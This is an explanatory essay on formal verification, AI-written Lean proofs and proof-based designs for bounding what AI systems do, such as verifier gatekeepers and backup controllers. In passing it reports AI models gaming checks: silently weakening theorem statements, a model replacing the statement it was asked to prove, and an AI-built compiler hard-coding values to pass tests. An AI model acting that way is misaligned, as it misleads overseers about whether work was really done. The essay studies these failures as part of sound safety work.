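# Formal Verification and Proof-Based AI Safety as AI Learns to Prove Theorems and Write Code

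## What a machine-checked proof is and how AI learned to write one

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a program or a hardware design meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement allows. Researchers began building software that checks proofs in the 1960s, but for most of the time since, only specialists used it, because writing the proofs took too much skilled labour. In the past few years AI companies have trained language models (AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and code) to write both such proofs and programs far faster than human teams can.

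This has raised hopes in computer science and AI safety. Some researchers expect that software proved correct will soon be common, and a few expect proofs that put firm limits on what an AI system can do. Others doubt that writing proofs was ever the main obstacle, or think that AI-driven cyberattacks and automated AI research will arrive before verification is ready. The disagreement is about what a proof about a program establishes and how the effort needed to produce one has changed.

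### Saying what a program must do

To prove that a program is correct, we need a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. The proof shows that the program meets it. For example, a function that sorts a list of numbers should turn [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. It isn't enough for the specification to require that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

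So the specification must also tie the output to the input. Requiring that the same numbers appear in both is closer, though it still lets a function turn [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] and lose a duplicate. The version that works requires each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. For every list L:

- sort(L) is in order, and
- for every number x, count(x, sort(L)) = count(x, L),

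where count(x, L) is the number of times x occurs in L. Even this leaves speed out. A function that tried every arrangement of the list until it hit an ordered one would satisfy both lines, and a list of twenty different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they write theorems for a computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard writes a short version of it in Lean, the proof software most popular with mathematicians, using Lean's natural numbers. These include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed but false; only a proof of it would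 fail. People usually discover this kind of error because they can't finish the proof. The weak sorting specification is more dangerous because it makes the theorem too easy to prove. The proof succeeds, so nobody has a reason to look again.

### Why testing cannot do the same job

Programmers normally check a function by running it on examples. If a function takes two 64-bit numbers, a standard size on modern processors, each number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. Testing a random sample finds common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a fault appears on one pair in a trillion, a billion random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time, but an attacker may find it by choosing inputs deliberately.

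A proof covers all the cases together by reasoning from the way the program works. A simple sorting method treats the empty list as already sorted. Given a longer list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then puts the first number back just ahead of the first element that is at least as large. The proof has the same shape:

1. Inserting a number x into an ordered list leaves it ordered, because everything ahead of x is smaller, everything after it is at least as large, and the other numbers keep their order. Insertion also adds x once and removes nothing, so the counts come out right.
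2. The method is correct on the empty list.
3. If it is correct on every list of n numbers, it is correct on every list of n + 1, because it sorts n of them correctly and then makes one insertion.

Steps 2 and 3 together cover lists of every length, so a few lines prove infinitely many cases. Mathematicians call this form of argument induction.

### Proof assistants and automatic verifiers

People make mistakes in proofs as they do in programs, and proofs about software are so long and dull that human readers skim them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software that checks every step of a proof for them. People write the definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that the software can check. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations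 of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

The kernel, a small program inside the proof assistant, checks proofs. It is surrounded by search tools, shortcuts and libraries of earlier results. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count. These tools and libraries only propose proofs, and the kernel rechecks each one against the basic rules of the logic. The check is the same whether a professor, a search program or a language model wrote the proof.

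The division of labour works because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the verified compiler CertiRocq, notes that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Checking a proof that has already been written is routine for a computer.

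Some things must still be taken on trust, and verification engineers call these the trusted base. It consists of the kernel, the axioms (statements accepted without proof), and, for a program, the mathematical model of the hardware and any parts that nobody has proved. Kernels, including Lean's, have had bugs. One remedy is to check a proof with several kernels. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

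Automatic verifiers such as Dafny, Verus and GNATprove require less work from the programmer. The programmer writes fairly ordinary code and annotates it with what must be true when a function starts, when it ends, and on every pass through a loop. The condition that holds on every pass is called the loop invariant. For a sorting loop, it might be that the first i elements are in order and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the original. When i reaches the end of the list, the invariant is the same as the specification.

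The verifier turns the annotations into proof obligations, which are logical formulas that must hold if the code is correct, and passes them to a solver. This is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The verifier has it search for an input that meets the starting conditions but breaks the final ones. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the obligation holds. If it finds one, the programmer has a counterexample to study. Sometimes the solver runs out of time, and the programmer adds an intermediate step and tries again. Usually no small kernel rechecks the solver's answer, so the solver, a large and intricate program, becomes part of the trusted base.

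### What a proof used to cost

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware (unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the 2009 figures as 8,700 lines of C code, 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years of work, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of C. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translation into machine code is correct, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*.

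Formal proofs in mathematics took no less labour. Hales puts the Kepler proof at about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. That is roughly 25,000 lines per person-year, compared with 14,000 for CompCert and 10,000 for seL4. Lines in different systems are not strictly comparable, but the figures give a fair idea of what a skilled person could produce in a year. Few people had the skill. Kleppmann's estimate, which he calls a wild guess, is a few hundred worldwide.

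### Training a model against a checker

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, determine how likely each next token is. Training on existing text gives it a rough ability to write Lean. Developers can then sharpen that ability with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which means rewarding the outputs that an automatic check accepts. For proofs, one round of the loop runs like this:

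1. The training system gives the model a theorem statement in Lean's language.
2. The model writes several candidate proofs, say eight.
3. Lean compiles each candidate, and the kernel accepts or rejects it.
4. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the accepted proofs become more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

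The system then moves to another statement, and repeats this a very large number of times. In the simplest form of the algorithm, the change in step 5 is proportional to the average, over the eight attempts, of

(R − b) × ∇ log p(proof | statement)

Here R is the reward, b is the average reward of the eight, and the last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the model more likely to write that proof. If two of the eight succeed, b is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure has a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the statement. Developers therefore need many statements that the model can prove some of the time. One way to get them is autoformalisation, in which a machine translates ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language.

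Machine-checked proofs don't need human graders, who are slow and expensive and can be won over by a fluent wrong argument. A model trained on human judgements therefore learns partly to sound convincing. A kernel applies the same rules to every attempt, regardless of style. Kleppmann makes the related point that it hardly matters if a model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

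The reward is useful only if the model proves the intended theorem. If the model could alter the theorem statement, it could earn the reward by proving something easier, so the training system has to keep the model from changing the statement. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models in everyday use also sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. This is specification gaming, which means passing a check by weakening or evading it instead of doing the intended work.

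For ordinary program code, tests take the kernel's place. The developers set a programming task, run the model's program against tests it has not seen, and reward the versions that pass. Training is otherwise the same, and again no person reads the code. But passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness than passing the kernel's check, since tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A sorting function that failed only on lists of more than a thousand numbers would still earn the full reward if no test used a list that long.

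Checkers are also useful after training. A model can compile a draft proof, read the error message and revise, sometimes for hours without supervision. Its parameters stay fixed, so these corrections affect only the current task.

### The record in mathematics, 2024 to 2026

The first widely noticed result came in 2024, when AlphaProof helped Google DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof had learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. *Nature* published the work in November 2025, according to the Lean developers' timeline. By then, three AI systems had performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 contest, and one of them, Harmonic's Aristotle, had produced Lean proofs of all its solutions.

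Research proofs can run to hundreds of pages and depend on a century of earlier work, while Olympiad solutions are short. Most of the progress since the Olympiad results has been in the length of the proofs AI can formalise, and Hales lists the steps. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. produced a Lean proof of the prime number theorem, with people helping whenever the AI got stuck. In March 2026 it formalised the proof of the densest way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines that were later cut to 200,000. In May a group at Meta formalised a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks.

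On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in 1995. By Anthropic's account, dozens of copies of its Claude model worked for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. Early attempts failed because the copies lost track of the state of the project. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which, so that each copy could see what to prove next. A researcher occasionally gave instructions, such as which theorem to finish first. The run produced about six billion output tokens.

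The account of how little human help Claude had comes from Anthropic itself, but anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof. Buzzard compiled it on a machine with 96 processor cores and ran a tool that compares the theorem in the code with the standard statement, and it passed, as he reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He also said the result tells mathematicians essentially nothing new, since hardly anyone doubted the theorem. But the speed impressed him. He had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a different and more modern proof of the theorem, and had promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s. Anthropic has not said how much it spent over its 11 days, and Buzzard wondered whether it was more than his grant.

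Days later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published a Lean version with it. In October it released 722 mathematics papers at once. With these papers, the difference between a statement and its proof began to matter in practice. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard, writing on Xena, counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that Lean code was attached could easily think so. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

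After that release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Their judgement is worth taking seriously because they have spent years building Lean's library by hand, and some of them stand to lose work to AI. They also warned that formalising everything in a hurry would probably do lasting damage.

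The largest claim came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published no conventional paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result after four checks:

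- The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels accepted the exported proof, including two that come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one (assuming that set theory is sound).

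The export contains only the raw proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with the last check.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own tests and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted. It is more than 200 times shorter than the first proof, which is a good reason not to compare AI line counts with the human figures for seL4 or Kepler as if a line meant the same amount of work in each.

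No person yet understands the whole argument. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page working draft, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution and had not decided on an award in early December, according to the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the institute described the proof as "found and formally verified" and said that its rules are still based on the principles of correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

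## The view that cheap proofs will make verified software ordinary

Verified software has been rare mainly because proofs took so much labour, and AI systems can now write long proofs in days. Some researchers and companies conclude that proofs will soon accompany ordinary software, much as tests do today. Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, predicted this in December 2025, before most of the mathematical results that now support it. He argued that proofs would soon take far less labour, that AI-written code needs some check other than human review, and that a proof checker rejects the mistakes language models make.

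He explains the old obstacle in economic terms. For most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and users bear much of the damage. A developer who looks only at money gains from a proof when

cost of the proof < s × p × L

where L is the damage a flaw would do, p is the chance of that damage without the proof, and s is the share of it that the developer pays for. Suppose L is $10 million, p is 5% and s is one fifth. The right-hand side is then $100,000. A proof that took 20 person-years, as seL4's did, would cost $4 million at $200,000 a person-year. Halving that cost would make no difference to the decision, but cutting it a hundredfold, to $40,000, would make the proof worth buying. Many other programs would cross the line at about the same time, so a technique that stayed rare for decades could spread quickly.

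The full argument has five premises, and each one depends on further conditions:

1. AI makes proofs cheap. The skill that models have shown in mathematics must carry over to ordinary programs, and the proofs must stop needing an expert's guidance, which Kleppmann said they still needed in 2025.
2. People cannot review AI-written code as fast as it arrives, and tests do not fill the gap. The faults that slip through must also cost enough for somebody to pay for a proof.
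3. A proof checker makes the model's mistakes harmless. The kernel must be sound, and the model must have no way to change the theorem.
4. People can write the specification. It must be simpler than the program, because otherwise reading it saves no work, and it must include everything important.
5. A proof gives defenders an advantage over attackers. It must cover all the code that an attacker can reach, and the real machine must behave like the mathematical model of it.

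If all five hold, developers will choose proved components as routinely as they now choose open-source libraries. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes this future in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), his fullest statement of the case.

### Code that nobody reads

De Moura begins with how much code AI now writes. Google and Microsoft reported that AI wrote 25–30% of their new code, and Anthropic used parallel copies of its model to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux system, but nobody had proved it correct, and de Moura says it contained hard-coded values to pass its tests. He also expects reviewers to read less carefully as AI code improves, because they will have little reason to check code that is usually right. Even careful human review misses serious bugs. Heartbleed, a bug in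 the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the private communications of millions of users, went unnoticed through two years of review.

His best example is an AI that rewrites an encryption library. The new code always gives the right output, so it passes every output test. But one of its branches depends on the bits of the secret key, and the paths take slightly different times. An attacker who measures the delays can work out the key. An attempt to prove that no branch or memory access depends on the key would fail on this code, revealing the fault before release. This works only if the specification includes the timing requirement, and a developer who thought only about correct outputs would leave it out.

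The worry about quality has some independent support. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) describes a January 2026 Carnegie Mellon study that found AI coding tools speed up development but can degrade the code and slow projects later.

### The case for Lean

De Moura argues that the verifier must be separate from the AI that writes the code. A company that sold both would have a conflict of interest, so he wants the verifier to be open source and outside any one vendor's control. Its kernel should be a few thousand lines, short enough for a person to audit completely.

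De Moura also prefers proof assistants to automatic verifiers. After each step of a proof, Lean shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available, which helps a model choose its next step. A solver that returns only pass or fail gives the model little to learn from, and its proofs may break when the solver is updated or a programmer rewords a specification. This is a fair complaint, though it omits the counterexamples that solvers can return. De Moura has worked on Lean for more than twelve years and is not neutral. The Beneficial AI Foundation, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, has hedged by working on the same Rust cryptography library in both Verus and Lean.

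"A proof cannot be gamed," de Moura writes. The theorem statement still can be, so somebody has to read it at the end.

### Who writes the specification

Tegmark calls the new way of working "vericoding". In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he explains that a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and its proof. His foundation is trying this on Signal, a messaging service that de Moura says protects the messages of more than 100 million people. In April 2026 the foundation, Signal and the organisation that develops Lean announced Signal Shot, a public project to verify Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. Volunteers are to prove that the protocol is secure, using paper-like models, and that individual functions are correct, then join the two sets of proofs.

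Tegmark's (2026) slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, describe a division of labour in which people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs. People still read the proofs to judge whether others will be able to maintain them. The foundation's software lists every axiom and unfinished proof in a project, with the reason for each, so that users can see what a "verified" project still assumes without proof.

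Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, has a similar aim at &Truth, the Palo Alto company where he is co-founder and co-chief executive. "We can apply the same formal methods to verifying software," he told Cade Metz of *The New York Times*. &Truth wants AI to do in hours or days what takes experts years. Metz writes that training AI for this is much harder than training it for mathematics, because software is messier and someone must first specify how each program should behave.

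Kleppmann thinks this is manageable, since writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". That means verification will take less work than it used to. But for verification to replace ordinary code review, a specification must be easier to get right than the code is to read.

De Moura has a useful answer for some programs, which is to let a slow, simple program serve as the specification. Sorting a list by trying every arrangement, for example, is hopelessly slow but easy to understand. A developer could ask an AI for a fast version and a proof that

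fast(L) = slow(L) for every list L.

People then need to read only the slow program. This should work well for compression, file formats and databases, where a simple version of the right behaviour exists. It helps much less with a social media service, because, as The Indian Express points out, correct behaviour there is hard to define.

### One flaw against a whole class of flaws

The security argument starts from AI's success at finding bugs. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal methods company Galois, describes Mozilla's use of Claude Mythos and other models on the Firefox browser. In one month Mozilla found and fixed 423 security bugs, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use such models too, and they need only one good bug that defenders have missed.

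Suppose a program has 423 flaws and its defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding them all is 0.99⁴²³, or about 1.4%. To raise that to 90%, they would have to cut their chance of missing each flaw from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000.

A proof changes the task by ruling out a whole class of flaws at once. Metz's example is a bug that makes a program write too much data into memory and corrupt whatever lies next to it. The theorem that excludes this bug is roughly that every write the program makes, on any input, stays inside the space reserved for it. Once the theorem is proved, an attacker has no input to find that breaks this rule, and searching longer with a better bug-finding model won't turn one up. The defenders don't need to know how many bugs of this kind there once were or where they were.

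A proof rules out only the flaws that its theorem describes, and only in the code that it covers. A program that never touches the wrong memory can still send a message to the wrong person. Attackers will also move to the unproved parts and the interfaces between proved ones. Galois discusses these interfaces in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*. Researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of what a C program means. If one team proves a program correct under one definition and another team proves a compiler correct under a different one, the two proofs don't combine, and the mismatch can leave a flaw that neither proof rules out. Galois wants a single shared definition for each major language and proved translations from source code down to hardware. This will take a lot of work, and the advantage to defenders will be uneven until somebody does it.

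### Speeding up defence

Supporters of differential technological development want to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. General progress in AI does not obviously help, since a model that finds bugs for Mozilla can also find them for an intruder. Proofs favour defenders more, because a proof that a program can't be broken into in a particular way makes everyone who runs it safer and gives attackers little. For this reason, de Moura calls each verified open-source component a permanent public good. So a funder who can't slow the spread of AI hacking skill can still pay to apply the same reasoning ability to defence.

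A tool for proving programs correct can also find their weak points, because the place where a proof attempt fails often marks a real flaw. Defenders benefit only if they run the tool on their own code before attackers do and get the corrected version to users.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for a version of this strategy for years under the name d/acc. The programme for *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) lists crypto security and biodefence as defensive technologies to accelerate. He opposed slowing or pausing AI and wanted faster work on defences instead, according to the summary of *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2024).

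Buterin supports formal verification, but more cautiously than de Moura or Galois. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik*, an essay from May that ChainCatcher published in translation, treats AI bug-hunting as a severe but temporary problem. He expects defenders to end up better off, and he sees proofs as speeding up a long improvement that also came from memory-safe languages, better testing and sandboxes, which limit the damage a program can do. He points out that Mozilla reached an equally hopeful conclusion about its own bugs without mentioning formal verification. Mozilla believes that defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If that is right, Galois's claim that nobody can patch their way to safety is too strong, because defenders would need to remove only the flaws that attackers' tools can find, not every flaw.

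Buterin thinks proofs are most useful when the goal is much simpler than the program. His example is a STARK, a cryptographic method for showing that a computation was done correctly without repeating it. The software is very intricate, but its main requirement is only that if the check accepts a claim that program P turns input x into output y, then either the claim is true or somebody has broken the underlying hash function. User interfaces are the opposite case, because a definition of security can grow as long as the code, according to a later statement by Buterin summarised in the Turkish report *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt*.

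He also doubts that software can be "provably correct" in the ordinary sense, because nobody can write down everything that people intend. He sees tests, type checks and proofs as different ways of stating the same intention, and thinks programmers benefit when a machine confirms that these statements agree. But the statements can still share a mistake. He imagines ten versions of Ethereum's virtual machine that are provably equivalent but have the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions. Leanstral, a small model trained to write Lean, also once cheated by replacing the statement he had asked it to prove.

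Buterin proposes keeping a small secure core, such as part of an operating system or Ethereum itself, and using the extra power of AI to prove it correct. Code written with less care would run outside the core with very few permissions. By September he was saying that teams must verify whole programs, not only the parts they consider critical, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*. He conceded in the same statement that a definition of security can run past a thousand lines and still miss something. He holds nearly 90% of his net worth in cryptocurrency, so he would lose heavily if he were wrong about defence.

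### The money behind the view

Investors have paid most for companies that began with mathematics. Axiom Math raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion in March 2026, when it was a year old and had about 20 employees, according to The Indian Express. Its rival Harmonic raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion in November 2025. In October 2026, Harmonic extended its Aristotle system to programs written in C and chip designs written in Verilog (Soni, Reuters, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*). Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, which invested in Axiom, gave a reason similar to Kleppmann's. He said the biggest problem with AI-written code is not knowing when it contains a bug, but he claimed only "early signs" that Axiom's technology can help.

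Companies that started with software have raised far less. Theorem, which builds tools to check AI-written programs, raised $6 million in a seed round led by Khosla Ventures, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*. Inc. Russia reports $70 million in funding for &Truth but gives no source, so that figure is less certain than the others.

Khosla also led a $27 million round, announced in June, for Pramaana Labs (2026), which applies the same idea outside software. The company translates tax law, medical protocols and financial rules into a formal language, then uses a proof engine to either prove an answer or identify the rule it breaks. The proofs show that an answer follows from the rules as the company encoded them, so customers depend on the encoding as programmers depend on a specification.

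## The view that proofs can bound what an AI system does

A theorem about a sorting function covers the program's inputs and outputs. That isn't enough for an AI system that runs a power grid or drives a car, because the harm happens outside the program. A command to open a valve can be harmless on a dry day and cause a flood on a wet one, so a proof that the command is safe has to account for the weather.

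Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of designs for proofs of this kind. The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as well as Tegmark and Barrett, who also work on verified software. Each design has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the outside world.
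- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence that others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

### How an action passes the verifier

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a storage tank, and its job is to keep the tank as full as possible. The tank overflows above 100 centimetres. Rain adds between 0 and 5 centimetres a minute, and an emergency drain can remove 10. These facts are the world model. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. Each minute goes like this:

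1. The AI system proposes an amount of water to pump in.
2. The verifier works out the highest level that could result. If the level is 70 and the proposal is 20, the answer is 70 + 20 + 5 = 95.
3. If the answer is 100 or less, the pump runs.
4. If the proposal is 30, the answer is 105. The verifier rejects it, and a simple backup controller shuts the pump and opens the drain for that minute.

If the tank starts at or below 100, it never overflows. Every approved action leaves the level at 100 or less, and the backup never raises it, because the drain removes more than the rain can add. The proof is by induction, as it was for sorting. It makes no assumption about the AI system, which could be badly trained or even trying to cause a flood.

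In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) calls this general kind of safeguard a gatekeeper. In one version he describes, the verifier must prove before every action that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state after it. If the verifier fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the proof from the previous step shows that it can still bring the system to a safe state.

The verifier can also check a whole policy in advance. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation, so for the tank, the proof would have to cover every level the water could reach. This takes more work before the system starts, but it avoids a delay before each action.

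Either way, Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor to compare the model with what happens. If the level rises by 8 centimetres in a minute while the pump is off, the rain has exceeded the model's range and the proof no longer applies. The backup should then take control. It has to suit the setting, since switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous.

### The guarantee and how risk adds up

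Real equipment fails, so the guarantee is normally a probability. Let M be the set of allowed world models, S the specification, π the AI system's policy and ε the risk that people are willing to accept. The guarantee is:

for every m in M, P(S holds | m, π) ≥ 1 − ε

The formal definition in the 2024 paper is more general. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score from 0 to 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the score falls in a permitted range. In the formula above, the score is the probability of staying safe and the permitted range is 1 − ε to 1.

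The guarantee uses a set of models because nobody knows exactly how the world will behave. Suppose the tank's designers had used a single model in which 2 centimetres of rain, the average, falls every minute. At a level of 70, the verifier would have approved pumping in 28, and a minute with 5 centimetres of rain would then bring the level to 103. To use a range, the designers only need to know the maximum rainfall, whereas giving each amount of rain a probability would also require knowing how often storms come and whether one wet minute makes the next more likely.

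Because people are harder to predict than rain, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for every action on the list. Allowing for more possibilities makes the system safer but limits what it can do. If the tank's model included rain of up to 10 centimetres a minute, the verifier would approve at most 5 centimetres of pumping at a level of 85, down from 10.

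Small risks also add up over time. Suppose the pump's valve can stick open, and the verifier has proved that the chance of an overflow in any one minute is at most one in a million. Over 10,000 minutes, which is about a week, the total risk is at most

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01, or 1%.

This holds even if the failures are correlated. But the same risk every minute can add up to a 41% chance of an overflow over a year. To keep the yearly risk below 1%, the verifier would have to prove a bound of about 2 in 100 million per minute.

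Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation for mistakes in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance of a modelling error per minute would add another 1% a week, for a total of at most 2%. The verifier proves only the first 1%, while the second depends on somebody's judgement of how good the model is. The objection that the world is too complex to model is an objection to that second figure.

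### Options from weak to strong

Few systems are as simple as a water tank, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The opinions of human judges | Improvised tests |
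| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, with tests against models that people have made | Rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Standard tests that allow comparison between systems |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomised conditions |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal rules that rely on neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
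| 5 | None; the specification covers every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
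| 9 | | | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Neither the weakest level, Level 0, nor the strongest, Level 5, includes a world model. At Level 0 this is because nobody has written the assumptions down, and at Level 5 it is because the theorem doesn't need any. One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

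According to the paper, only verifiers at Levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees, and ordinary testing falls below those levels. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A million trouble-free miles is also weaker evidence of a self-driving car's safety than it seems. A car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure, and other drivers may behave differently once they are used to it.

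The paper's examples vary in how close they are to the strong end. One is an AI system that translates C programs into Rust. The new program must behave like the old one and be free of certain kinds of security flaw, and engineers can already write these requirements formally. Another is a medical system that must diagnose diseases precisely, but turning that goal into a specification would be a research project of its own.

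### Why a stronger AI should make better proofs

People who hold this view expect AI progress to help because, as in mathematics, a simple program checks each proof, so the program that finds it doesn't have to be trustworthy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that the checker for the proof system Metamath is only 300 lines of Python.

Certificates extend this to machines that act in the physical world. For the tank, a certificate for a whole policy could be the statement that the level never goes above 100. A checker only has to confirm that the tank starts at or below 100 and that no single minute can take it from there to above 100. The certificate works like a loop invariant in a program. People can't realistically write a certificate by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but developers may be able to train another network to produce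 one. A common type, called a Lyapunov function, gives each state of the system a number that falls as the system moves towards stable operation. Finding a suitable function can be very hard, but checking that the number always falls is much easier.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to get better at breaking proofs into parts. If a proof is a string of 100 binary symbols, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10³⁰. If a model can split the problem into two goals with proofs of 50 symbols each, it has to search only 2 × 2⁵⁰ strings, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Choosing a good split is something language models can learn from human proofs.

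But a checker can't determine whether the world model is accurate or whether the specification matches what people want. In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems help write both. He would keep these systems at roughly human level and have people review every change, while the AI system that searches for proofs could be far more capable than any human. The argument for an untrusted prover therefore applies only to the proof search.

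### The claim that nothing else is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues see guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio that also includes testing and research into how neural networks work. Tegmark and Omohundro go further. They argue that proof is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their main argument has four steps:

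1. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement which is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Computers have a finite number of states. So if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. We therefore need systems that have a proof of safety.

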